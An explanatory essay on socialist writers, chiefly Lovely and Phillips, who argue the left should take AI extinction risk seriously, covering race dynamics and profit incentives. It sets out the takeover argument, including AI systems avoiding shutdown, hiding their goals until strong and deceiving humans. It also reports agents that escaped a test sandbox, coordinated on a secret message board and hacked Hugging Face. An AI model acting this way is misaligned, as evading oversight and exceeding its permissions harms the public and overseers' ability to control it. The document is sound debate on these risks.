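# Socialist writers who argue the left should take AI extinction risk seriously

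## What is the claim that AI could kill everyone, and why does it divide the left?

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Several of the world's most cited computer scientists think the chance is large enough that governments should act, and the heads of some AI companies have publicly agreed. Since 2023, a small number of socialist journalists have repeated the warning and used it to criticize the industry. They argue that firms competing for profit are risking the lives of people who never agreed to the risk. Most left-wing writers on AI disagree, and regard talk of extinction as hype that serves the companies or as a distraction from what AI already does to workers and the poor.

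In this dispute, "the left" means a fairly small group of socialist and radical magazines, chiefly Jacobin and Current Affairs in the United States, and the writers around them, rather than the Democratic Party.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that does most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. This combines two definitions. *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Garrison Lovely's 2024 cover story for Jacobin, defines AGI as a system at least as good as humans at almost any intellectual task. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes it as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Jacobin's review of Lovely's book *Obsolete*, features that phrase prominently. OpenAI's definition is more telling for a socialist because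 it is based on the paid work a machine can take over.

Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. For a superintelligence nobody has managed it. OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 on the premise that the problem was unsolved, as Lovely told the editor Nathan Robinson in an interview for Current Affairs, *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*

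Existential risk, or x-risk, covers extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a lasting loss of control to machines that leave people alive. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Lovely cites, nearly half put the combined chance of extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10 percent or more. Magazine writers use the term more loosely. The line under the headline of Jacobin's review lists "extreme labor market disruption" among AI's existential risks, though that would be a lesser disaster.

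As of late 2026, the leading AI systems work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also evaded their developers' controls. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips recounts how a swarm of OpenAI agents got out of a sealed test environment, went onto the open internet against explicit instructions and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

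### The argument in four steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), well before ChatGPT. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mostly on AI safety, restates it briefly in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). Lovely presents it to socialist readers, and the British socialist author Richard Seymour sets it out in order to reject it in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). All four versions have much the same structure.

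1. AI systems come to match people and then exceed them. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude local search, and Häggström thinks it would be bizarre if that search had happened on the best possible brain. Engineers can borrow evolution's methods and have the brain itself as a template. Once machines do AI research as well as people do, they can work on their own successors, and progress may speed up enormously. This is the "intelligence explosion". Lovely explains it through population: if a trained model does a day's human work for a few dollars, it pays to run another copy, and another, until there are billions of digital workers, some of them designing better AI. Some proponents think no single system would have to be superintelligent, because enough copies would do.

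2. They may acquire goals that nobody intended. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train the system on large amounts of data, and complex behaviour emerges that they cannot fully explain. The AI developer Connor Leahy told Lovely it was like "poking something in a Petri dish". Lovely gives a small example of how this goes wrong: a program meant to eliminate the sorting errors in a list deleted the list, and an empty list has no errors in it. More intelligence would not obviously help. According to the "orthogonality thesis", almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a machine could be brilliant and still want nothing except more paperclips.

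3. Most goals reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A machine makes no paperclips after someone has switched it off. It makes fewer if it is short of money or computing power, and fewer again if its owners give it some other goal. So a capable system has reason to stay on, gather resources and keep its goal intact, more or less whatever the goal is. The name for this is "instrumental convergence". It also has reason to hide any disagreement with its makers until it is strong enough to win, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". Malice does not come into it. Lovely borrows an image from Stephen Hawking, in which the builder of a hydroelectric project floods an anthill while having nothing against ants.

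4. People could not stop a far more capable opponent. The usual reply is that someone would pull the plug. Lovely answers that a system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. Nor would the system need robots, Häggström points out, as long as it could persuade or deceive humans into acting for it. In Seymour's retelling the machine copies itself onto other computers, takes over bioweapons laboratories and military systems, and perhaps gets hold of money to hire people. Seymour thinks all this a fantasy, largely because he denies that a language model has goals of its own.

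Häggström claims that if companies keep building more capable systems without solving alignment, they risk creating superintelligent ones with goals alien to ours, which could lead to human extinction. Alignment research tries to prevent this by making the systems' goals compatible with ours. A pause or a ban would act earlier, by keeping anyone from building systems that capable.

Some of the same people also fear that someone could deliberately use AI to do harm. Lovely writes that people like Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would worry about even an entirely passive system if it were powerful enough and in the wrong hands. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI tools could already fill in some of the steps in making a bioweapon that textbooks and search engines leave out,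 and might fill in all of them within two or three years.

### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a signed statement of one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The preamble, which DW noted was more than twice as long in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might open up discussion.

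Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio are the first two names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak more freely about the danger. They are followed by three chief executives, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Amodei. Nearly seven hundred people eventually signed, most of them academics by Lovely's count. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center for AI Safety pointed out their absence in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and Lovely later used it as evidence about the industry's motives.

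The sentence gives no probability or date and proposes no measures, which is presumably why so many people could sign it. Both people who wanted the companies shut down and people who ran them could agree with every word. Its brevity also left readers free to decide what the executives' motives were.

### Worriers, accelerationists and critics

Lovely's book divides the debate over AGI into three camps. The worriers believe that AGI is possible and that building it will probably have catastrophic effects. Their opponents call them "doomers". Bengio, one of the worriers, told Lovely that it should be a crime to try to build AI that is designed to have its own interests and is strong enough to overpower people.

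Accelerationists share the belief that AGI is coming and want it sooner. The best known is the billionaire investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AGI to bring an age of abundance and has written that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI are "a form of murder". A few people at this end of the debate do not rule out extinction. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), has said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

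The critics doubt that AGI is possible, let alone close, and tend to treat discussion of it as hype. Lovely's example is the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots," programs that piece words together from statistical patterns without understanding what the words mean.

These camps do not line up with the usual parties. Lovely notes that Elon Musk once sided with the Service Employees International Union against Andreessen and the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi. Worriers and critics both want to restrain the industry, but for different reasons. Critics and accelerationists agree on almost nothing except their objection to basing policy on a hypothetical catastrophe. Lovely calls his own position, a fourth, "reformer". He sees present harms and possible catastrophes as products of the same competitive pressure and concentrated power.

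An older division between two communities of researchers and advocates, AI safety and AI ethics, underlies this dispute. Häggström describes AI safety as mainly concerned with what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. AI ethics deals with the systems already in use, including issues of bias, privacy, deepfakes and energy use. People often call these long-term and near-term concerns, but Häggström wants to drop those labels because many experts now expect the decisive breakthrough within years. The two fields overlap. Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed the 2023 statement, has also researched ways to reduce algorithmic bias. Not everyone in AI ethics is a critic in Lovely's sense, because a person can document a discriminatory loan algorithm without holding any view on whether AGI is possible.

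Relations between the two communities are still bad. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Häggström, said that they "despise each other" and compared them to the rival liberation fronts in Monty Python. Money is part of the problem. Deborah Raji, who studies flawed and discriminatory AI systems, told Lovely that one side "has just way more money and power than the other side". The leading funder of AI safety groups has been Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose money comes from a cofounder of Facebook. It has roots in effective altruism, the movement to do the most good per unit of money or effort. On the ethics side, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in 2020 after a dispute over a draft of the "stochastic parrots" paper.

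### Why the warning is awkward for socialists

Given that history, it is easy to see why the left sympathised with AI ethics. The field was about discrimination, surveillance and bad jobs, which socialists already wrote about, and its researchers had been in open conflict with their employers. Lovely observed in 2024 that socialists who discussed AI usually discussed discrimination or automation, and that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" on extinction. He complained that socialists were "ceding their seat at the table" by not engaging with what future systems could do, in a newsletter post titled *My Cover Story in Jacobin*.

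The warning also divides the left because of who is giving it. Months before he cofounded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Readers who already distrust Silicon Valley will question his motives. Lovely told Robinson that many on the left believe executives talk about extinction insincerely, to hype their products or delay regulation, and conceded that there was some truth in this. Critics on the left call the pattern "criti-hype", a term the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

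But the same warning can also be used against the industry. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* makes this argument in its title. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that fear of extinction was, on the merits, "a very anti-industry belief to have", because the law should very severely restrict a company that might kill everyone. Socialists can argue this way without trusting Altman, but they have to accept that the danger might be real, which the critics do not.

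The disagreement intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He said that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent. Seymour responded on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit". He argued this at length in Jacobin on 16 September, though he granted that Coxon and Hubinger were probably sincere. Phillips, who quoted the post, argued the opposite in the same magazine the next day. A week later Jacobin ran Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), which said readers need not wait for a future catastrophe to see the havoc AI is causing.

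## Which socialist writers accept the risk, and how strong a claim does each make?

Two socialist journalists, Garrison Lovely and Leigh Phillips, have argued at length in Jacobin that the left should take the danger seriously, Lovely in the January 2024 cover story and Phillips in September 2026. Lovely claims that a few percent chance of extinction would be enough to act on. Phillips makes the weaker claim that advanced AI could do terrible damage whether or not extinction is plausible. Neither argues that AI will probably kill everyone.

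The stronger claim, that extinction is likely, comes from outside the socialist left. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who wants an international moratorium on large training runs, backed by the threat of military force. Lovely, who interviewed him for the cover story, called this position radical but granted that it follows naturally from how dangerous Yudkowsky thinks AI is.

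### Lovely before the cover story

Lovely, a freelance journalist in Brooklyn, told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024) that he became a socialist and an effective altruist at about the same time. He also described working for the consultancy McKinsey on a project for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which turned to hiring more deportation officers when Donald Trump became president. Lovely asked a senior partner what would have stopped McKinsey from helping the Nazis buy barbed wire for their camps. The partner said something about McKinsey being a values-based organisation. Lovely later wrote about the firm for The Nation.

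Lovely sees effective altruism and socialism as radically egalitarian, because both hold that a stranger overseas matters as much as a neighbour. Seeing that some people are billionaires while others die for want of $5,000, effective altruists conclude that people should give more away, and socialists conclude that society allocates its resources badly. He acknowledges that effective altruists have relied on billionaires' money and like to influence powerful people behind the scenes, whereas the left believes in mass movements. He favours gradual socialism and distrusts attempts to change everything at once. He would take healthcare and natural monopolies out of the market, and he likes cooperatives and workers on company boards.

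Lovely brought both commitments together in *The Socialist Case for Longtermism*, which he wrote for Jacobin in September 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Longtermism holds that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. Lovely starts by pointing out that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has around 700,000 years left, and the people who live in that time will vastly outnumber those alive today. He argues that socialists want to take power from a ruling class and give it to the many, but sometimes overlook the power that the living have over people not yet born. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone breaks a bottle in the woods and the glass cuts a girl a hundred years later. That she did not exist when the bottle was broken is no excuse. Socialists already reason this way about climate change.

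The headcount bears on how bad human extinction would be, not on how likely AI, or anything else, is to cause it. That severity matters a good deal when Lovely argues from small chances.

### The cover story of January 2024

Lovely held off writing about AI when ChatGPT came out because he had no technical background. He told Robinson he changed his mind after seeing that much of the coverage either repeated company press releases or dismissed the technology out of hand. He spent five months on "Can Humanity Survive AI?" and, by his count in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, interviewed or corresponded with three dozen people. They included Bengio and Yudkowsky, AI ethics researchers such as Joy Buolamwini and Raji, and the complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell, who told him there was no evidence for the extinction case.

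Lovely complained in the story that the left had kept quiet about extinction, and he explained why more fully to Greenberg. He said the people who care most about AI are mostly not leftists and are often hostile to the left, so leftists tend to lump anyone worried about AI in with their political enemies. The few leftists who did follow the subject happened to be very sceptical of what the technology could do. Lovely guessed, without citing any survey of socialists, that an ordinary democratic socialist would see it differently if given an honest description of what the companies are attempting.

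Lovely is more cautious about the danger than his title suggests. He calls the existential risks "inherently speculative" and says there is still nothing close to a scientific consensus that humans could permanently lose control to machines. Bengio told him that maybe 5 percent of machine learning researchers now paid attention to the question, up from something like 0.1 percent. Lovely responds by comparing AI risk to global warming. Scientists first proposed in the late nineteenth century that burning carbon could warm the climate, and they took nearly a hundred years to agree on it. He argues that if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, there may not be decades to spare. The comparison is a decent reason not to wait for unanimity, but it does little to show that the hypothesis is true, since plenty of early minority views in science never won acceptance because they were wrong.

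Lovely also addresses readers who reject the extinction risk. He thinks even an AGI that only matched human abilities would be terrifying, because it could be copied almost without limit and most of the copies would be working to make somebody money. Its builders would also have to decide what it should value, which Lovely compares to writing the constitution of a new country. He does not trust AI companies to make that decision.

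Lovely concludes that "it's capitalism versus humanity". He sets the trillion-dollar companies trying to make AI more powerful and profitable against all the groups trying to make it reflect values that clash with profit, whether they worry about extinction or biased loan decisions. A Jacobin reader could accept that conclusion and still put the chance of extinction at zero, so Lovely also needs to argue that competition for profit makes a catastrophe more likely.

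In the story, he discloses his ties to effective altruism. EA Funds, which gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, once gave him a grant to support publishing work at New York Focus, a nonprofit that covers New York politics. After encountering the movement in 2017, he began giving 10 to 20 percent of his income to charities working on global health and against factory farming. He also volunteered as a local organiser and worked at a global poverty nonprofit close to the movement. He says he looked at the movement's AI people "with some wariness", given how uncertain the problem was and how much avoidable suffering already existed. He also reports a grant that reflects poorly on Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million for safety work two years before the company created its for-profit arm.

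The grant seems minor, since it paid for reporting on New York, but Lovely's intellectual debt to effective altruism is larger. His account of profit comes from socialism, but his way of reasoning about small probabilities comes from effective altruism. He says such reasoning is a large part of what led effective altruists to AI.

### From the cover story to *Obsolete*

Lovely later started Obsolete, a newsletter about the economics and geopolitics of AI, and was reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. He kept writing for Jacobin. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, Lovely blamed a pressure campaign by the tech industry.

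By the time OR Books published *Obsolete* with The Nation in 2026, Lovely's emphasis had moved from extinction to work. He describes AGI in the book as a machine that produces labour itself, and says the companies building it are trying to replace human workers altogether. He still includes the danger to human life among the "grave risks" that the people running the project "so routinely" acknowledge. In *The Bosses' Oldest Dream*, written for Jacobin's readers, he also focuses on work, arguing that the people who designed the first computers had labour discipline in mind and that today's AI is already harming young white-collar workers.

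The argument that AI will replace workers is easier to make to socialists than the argument about extinction, because extinction is a forecast, whereas OpenAI's charter states its aim of outperforming people at most paid work. Lovely says he does not blame readers who doubt that the companies will succeed, but he asks them to look at how much money is behind the attempt.

### The events of September 2026 and Leigh Phillips

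Phillips wrote in response to a series of news stories about AI systems. Sabin reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (2026) that thousands of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, having coordinated on a secret message board during an internal safety test. Anthropic also announced breakouts by its own models. The two companies' announcements came roughly a week apart, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring.

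Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, objected to the word "rogue" when he spoke to Stokel-Walker for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said the system had done what its developers asked, but by cheating. People who fear extinction from AI would mostly agree with that description. Their argument requires only that a machine pursue its task by means its makers did not want, not that it rebel.

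On 8 September Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Phillips presents the escapes as what prompted him to leave, but Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he gave broader reasons in public. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

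Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Along with his estimate of more than 10 percent, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger offered the estimate as his own judgement. His admission about the missing plan is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the state of work that he runs.

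Fortune reported that Bernie Sanders took up the warning the day after Coxon resigned, pointing out that even the developers concede their work might endanger humanity. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, were already planning a bill to ban superintelligence. About a week later, Jacobin published Seymour's attack on the warnings, and then Phillips's essay appeared.

Phillips might not be expected to accept the risk, since he is a science writer who has spent years defending economic growth, industry and nuclear power against the environmental left. He also co-wrote *The People's Republic of Walmart*, which treats the internal planning of giant firms as evidence that socialist planning could work. In the new essay he admits that predictions of catastrophe have a bad record, citing overpopulation, the millennium bug, self-replicating nanotechnology that would turn the world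 to "grey goo", and the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole that would swallow the earth. He replies that the boy who cried wolf lived in a world with wolves in it, so each alarm needs to be checked against the evidence.

His main claim is modest. He writes that a person need not find extinction "especially plausible" to conclude that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics think. He cites Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the systems that banks run on, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has moved from ethical questions towards cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. This evidence suits his claim, because a banking collapse or a wave of cyberattacks would be a disaster that nearly everyone would survive.

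Phillips and Seymour disagree less about extinction than the two headlines suggest. Seymour's post on X dismissed AI risk altogether, and Phillips contradicts that. But in Jacobin Seymour is criticizing what the magazine's summary calls an "extinction fantasy", as opposed to the real damage AI is already doing. Somebody could accept most of what Phillips says about banks and hacking and still think extinction is a fantasy. They do disagree about whether the warnings from inside the industry deserve a hearing. Phillips thinks the urgent question is how unions and government regulation can together confront the dangers, without treating whistleblowers as tech bros.

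### Allies who are not socialists, and a socialist who half agrees

Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist, is the most prominent socialist to accept the warning, but he is a politician repeating what insiders have said and has not worked out his own case. Several others who often come up in these discussions are on or near the left but are not socialists. Lovely told Greenberg that opposing capitalism is almost an axiom of being a leftist, and these others do not meet that test.

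Matthew Butterick is a writer, programmer and lawyer who found out in 2022 that AI companies had trained their models on his work. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, he argues that AI would gradually corrode liberal democracy if it worked exactly as its makers intend, and could tip society irreversibly into some other political and economic order. This would require no malfunction or malicious intent, only that AI amplify the concentration of capital already under way. On the broad definition, this could count as an existential risk, since the loss might be permanent. But it is a different claim from AI extinction risk, because despite the title Butterick is not mainly worried about people dying. He also makes it in defence of liberal democracy, not of socialism.

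Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and is known for fighting monopolies, went further than Butterick on extinction. When the hosts of a New York Times podcast asked her in 2023 how likely AI was to kill everyone, she called herself an optimist and said 15 percent. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, best known for advocating a universal basic income, is a similar ally.

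Nathan Robinson, the socialist editor of Current Affairs, can see how people might kill on an enormous scale with AI's help, but not how a machine would do so for reasons of its own. In an interview with Lovely, he described how an AI with the brains of a thousand scientists might let one malicious person start a pandemic from a garage. He also said that the use of AI in war was perhaps what frightened him most in the near term. But after Coxon resigned, he wrote on X that he was still confused about how AI would kill literally everyone, and asked whether a robot was supposed to set up a secret lab and make a virus. His view of the danger is therefore close to Phillips's, though he remains far from Lovely on extinction.

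### The small-chance argument and its weak point

Lovely is the only one of these writers whose argument relies on probability. He argues that nobody can rule out that advanced AI will kill everyone, that the few surveys of experts suggest a chance of at least a few percent, and that extinction would be worse than any disaster that people survive. He concludes that even a few percent could be enough to make this the most important problem in the world. He set a lower threshold when he spoke to Clearer Thinking, saying that if someone believes there is a 1 percent chance that AI ends the world in the next fifty years, there is a very strong case for devoting huge resources to preventing it.

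About eight billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance of everyone dying means, on average, 80 million deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Most people would think a government negligent if it ignored such a risk.

The trouble starts when the cover story also counts future generations, for readers who give them any value. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, extinction would prevent about 90 trillion births over the 2022 essay's 700,000 years. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is then equivalent to losing 90 million lives, which is worse than a 1 percent chance was when only living people counted. Even a one-in-a-billion chance is equivalent to losing 90,000. By this reasoning, almost any story about the end of the world, however silly, outranks almost any ordinary injustice, as long as the story's probability isn't zero.

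Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises some astronomical benefit in return. You hardly believe the promise, but the stranger can always name a benefit so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007 and Bostrom wrote it up in 2009, so the people most associated with AI extinction risk have known about it for a long time.

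The objection does not defeat Lovely's version, because 1 percent is not a tiny probability. Aviation regulators act on far smaller ones, since they want the chance of a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to be no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. A socialist who finds longtermism repellent can also drop the 90 trillion, count only people now alive, and reach much the same conclusion about AI.

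Aviation engineers can calculate risk from the failure rates of parts, but there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate the risk of extinction. The percentages in this debate are therefore opinions, though some are very well informed. They are also easy to misread. The philosopher David Chalmers told Lovely that nobody has to be certain of human-level AI to worry about it, and that a 5 percent chance would be enough. That is the chance of the technology arriving. The chance of extinction is that figure multiplied by the chance that such a system then kills everyone. If the second chance were one in ten, the risk of extinction would be half a percent, or 40 million deaths on average. That is a tenth of what a reader would get by mistaking the 5 percent for the chance of extinction.

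The small-chance argument is about what people should do if they already accept a few percent chance of extinction. It does not address a critic who, like Seymour, thinks the whole story is confused and will not grant even half a percent. Support for the estimate itself has to come from evidence about how AI systems behave and where they are heading.

Accelerationists can use the same argument against delay. Andreessen counts the deaths that AI might have prevented, and a small chance that AI would stop some future plague could also be worth millions of lives on average. Lovely's side has one advantage, because a society can reverse a mistaken delay but not its own extinction. Even so, choosing between the two sides requires evidence about how likely each outcome is.

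The probability of extinction needed to justify acting also depends on the action. Lovely reports that companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, while AI safety groups and start-ups took in about $144 million in 2022. Lovely also cites a count from that year of about four hundred full-time safety researchers. Even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction would easily justify spending many times more on safety. Halting the industry is a much bigger demand, which a person who puts the chance at 1 percent could reasonably refuse, though it would be hard to refuse for anyone who accepts Hubinger's 10 percent.

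## Why would competition for profit make a catastrophe more likely?

Lovely blames capitalism for AI extinction risk because he thinks competition for profit makes the risk larger than it has to be. The first company to build a powerful system gets the reward, while everyone shares the danger. He therefore expects companies to take chances the public would refuse, even if the people running them mean well.

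### Why good intentions may not be enough

Being early in AI pays extremely well. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI from 2019 onwards, and Lovely reports that Microsoft's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion in the year after ChatGPT came out. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Google declared a "code red", accepted more risk and rushed out its chatbot Bard in 2023. Google staff objected, having called Bard "a pathological liar" and "cringe-worthy" in internal discussions.

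Google lowered its standards for Bard within months of falling behind, even though it was a very rich company. The haste also hurt its parent company, which lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Bard got a fact about a telescope wrong in an advertisement. Bard was a poor chatbot but not a dangerous one, so we can't infer from this episode what Google would do with a system its staff thought might kill people.

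That sort of punishment works only for mistakes people can see. Lovely told Robinson that companies will pay for some safety work because a chatbot that says something racist is bad for business. Research on controlling a superintelligence is harder to justify because customers won't notice if it is missing. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023, it gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had at the time. OpenAI disbanded the team after a year. Both leaders left, one of them complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and a later report found that the team had never received its 20 percent.

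The whole field had the same imbalance. A single AI conference in 2021 drew nearly 30,000 researchers, about 75 times the roughly 400 full-time safety researchers in Lovely's 2022 count. These figures are out of date, and they don't show how many safety researchers would be enough. But a company that expected its product to endanger everyone would presumably want more than one safety researcher for every 75 AI researchers.

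Lovely thinks investors have weakened the commitment of some leading labs to the aims beyond profit that they started with. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about how it would use their inventions. Google raised their pay and stock awards, and they stayed. A developer at a leading lab told Lovely that the people in charge mostly seek profit to raise funds, since they expect AI to make money unnecessary, but that the investors then push for profit in earnest. Lovely's other example is OpenAI's nonprofit board, which fired Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within a week. Anthropic now answers to stock market investors too. Its shares began trading in November 2026, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

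Meanwhile, the public bears most of the danger. Economists use the word externality for harm to people other than those whose decisions cause it, such as factory smoke. Lovely accuses AI companies of "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear".

He concludes that replacing the people at the top would not help much. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that AI development largely runs on cutting corners, and that under such intense competition he did not think "that intentions particularly matter". A lab that holds back loses customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. Socialists will recognize this argument from *Capital*, where Marx argued that competition forced even a kindly factory owner to impose the same long hours as his rivals.

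### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm worth $500 billion can earn $20 billion by launching a new system early, and that doing so adds a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output.

Society's expected loss is 0.1 percent of $100 trillion, or $100 billion, which is five times the $20 billion the firm earns. But the firm cannot lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is 0.1 percent of that, or $0.5 billion. It therefore launches, expecting a net gain of $19.5 billion.

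By its own accounts, the firm would not be reckless to keep launching until the added chance of disaster reached 4 percent, because 4 percent of $500 billion is $20 billion. But the launch is a bad deal for society above 0.02 percent, even if we count the firm's entire $20 billion as a public benefit. Between those two figures, the firm does well by launching at everyone else's expense.

Making the firm pay for the damage would not solve the problem, since a company worth $500 billion cannot pay $100 trillion. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls legal liability vital but says it is not enough on its own, because the incentives do not align.

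An accelerationist would object that the example leaves out the benefit to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their inventions create. If that held here, $20 billion for the firm would mean about $1 trillion for everyone, and society should want the launch too. This is a fair objection to banning the technology but a weaker one to delaying it, because launching six months early gives customers only six months of extra use, and much of the $20 billion may be business taken from a competitor.

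### Would owners gamble with their own lives?

The harder objection is that extinction would kill the owners too. A chemical company's shareholders can live far from the plant, but an AI company's shareholders could not escape human extinction. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, seems to have had this in mind when he said in a debate with Bengio, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it."

Owners' desire to survive doesn't fully solve the problem. An owner with a tenth of the invented firm would make $2 billion from the early launch and face a 0.1 percent chance of dying with everyone else. Plenty of people would accept that. People already pay to climb Everest, where roughly one in a hundred of those who go above base camp dies. But a 0.1 percent chance of extinction means eight million deaths on average. Extinction is still an externality because the owner gets a tenth of the money and only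 one eight-billionth of the deaths.

Few sane people would accept a one-in-five chance of death for any amount of money, so self-interest ought to rule out the largest risks. Greed is therefore a poor explanation for why Hubinger still works at Anthropic despite estimating the risk at more than 10 percent.

People may stay at an AI company because they expect somebody else to build the technology anyway. They may therefore think their own company adds nothing to the danger, or even reduces it. Roger Dearnaley illustrated this with hypothetical numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In his example, Anthropic has about an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster if it moves quickly, and anyone else has a 60 percent chance. If Anthropic drops out, the chance of disaster doubles from 20 to 40 percent,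 so stopping alone "becomes a bad bet".

The arithmetic is right, but every company can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic out of concern for safety, which added another competitor. An extra competitor may also make every company move faster. If Anthropic's presence cut its own odds of success from 80 to 55 percent, the world would have been better off without Anthropic, when the odds were 60 percent. Dario Amodei admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and this is one of Mowshowitz's main complaints about the company's strategy.

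There is good evidence that people inside the companies think this way. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it together. Coxon gave the same account of his colleagues when he resigned.

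Other owners may think the risk is tiny. Lovely uses the "unilateralist's curse" to explain how this could happen without anyone lying. If a group of biologists discovers how to make a disease deadlier, it takes only one of them to publish it. Many people have thought about whether AI could wipe out humanity, and only the most ambitious and risk-tolerant went on to found AI companies. If their estimates of the danger differ by chance, the founders will tend to be the people who guessed too low. Once they succeed, they have reasons not to revise the guess. Lovely told Robinson that Altman had talked less about extinction as he got closer to power and profit, and called the change "convenient".

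Lovely also allows that glory may be a motive. Sutton has written that creating digital superintelligence will be the greatest intellectual achievement of all time. Google cofounder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "sentimental nonsense", which suggests that he would not see the end of humanity as a loss in the way most people do. Leahy thinks some people in San Francisco would risk everyone's lives for a chance to live forever. The evidence here is weaker, since it consists of a few striking remarks and a critic's guess about motives. Glory also has little to do with profit, though people who seek it still need investors to pay for the data centres.

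The fear of rivals has the most support of these explanations, but it poses some difficulty for socialists, because a charity or government that was sure its rivals would go ahead could reason the same way.

### Is the fault capitalism or rivalry?

Governments have taken this kind of risk without a profit motive. In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb considered whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and in 1945 the government tested the bomb without asking the public. The project had begun out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany would not, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but almost nobody else did.

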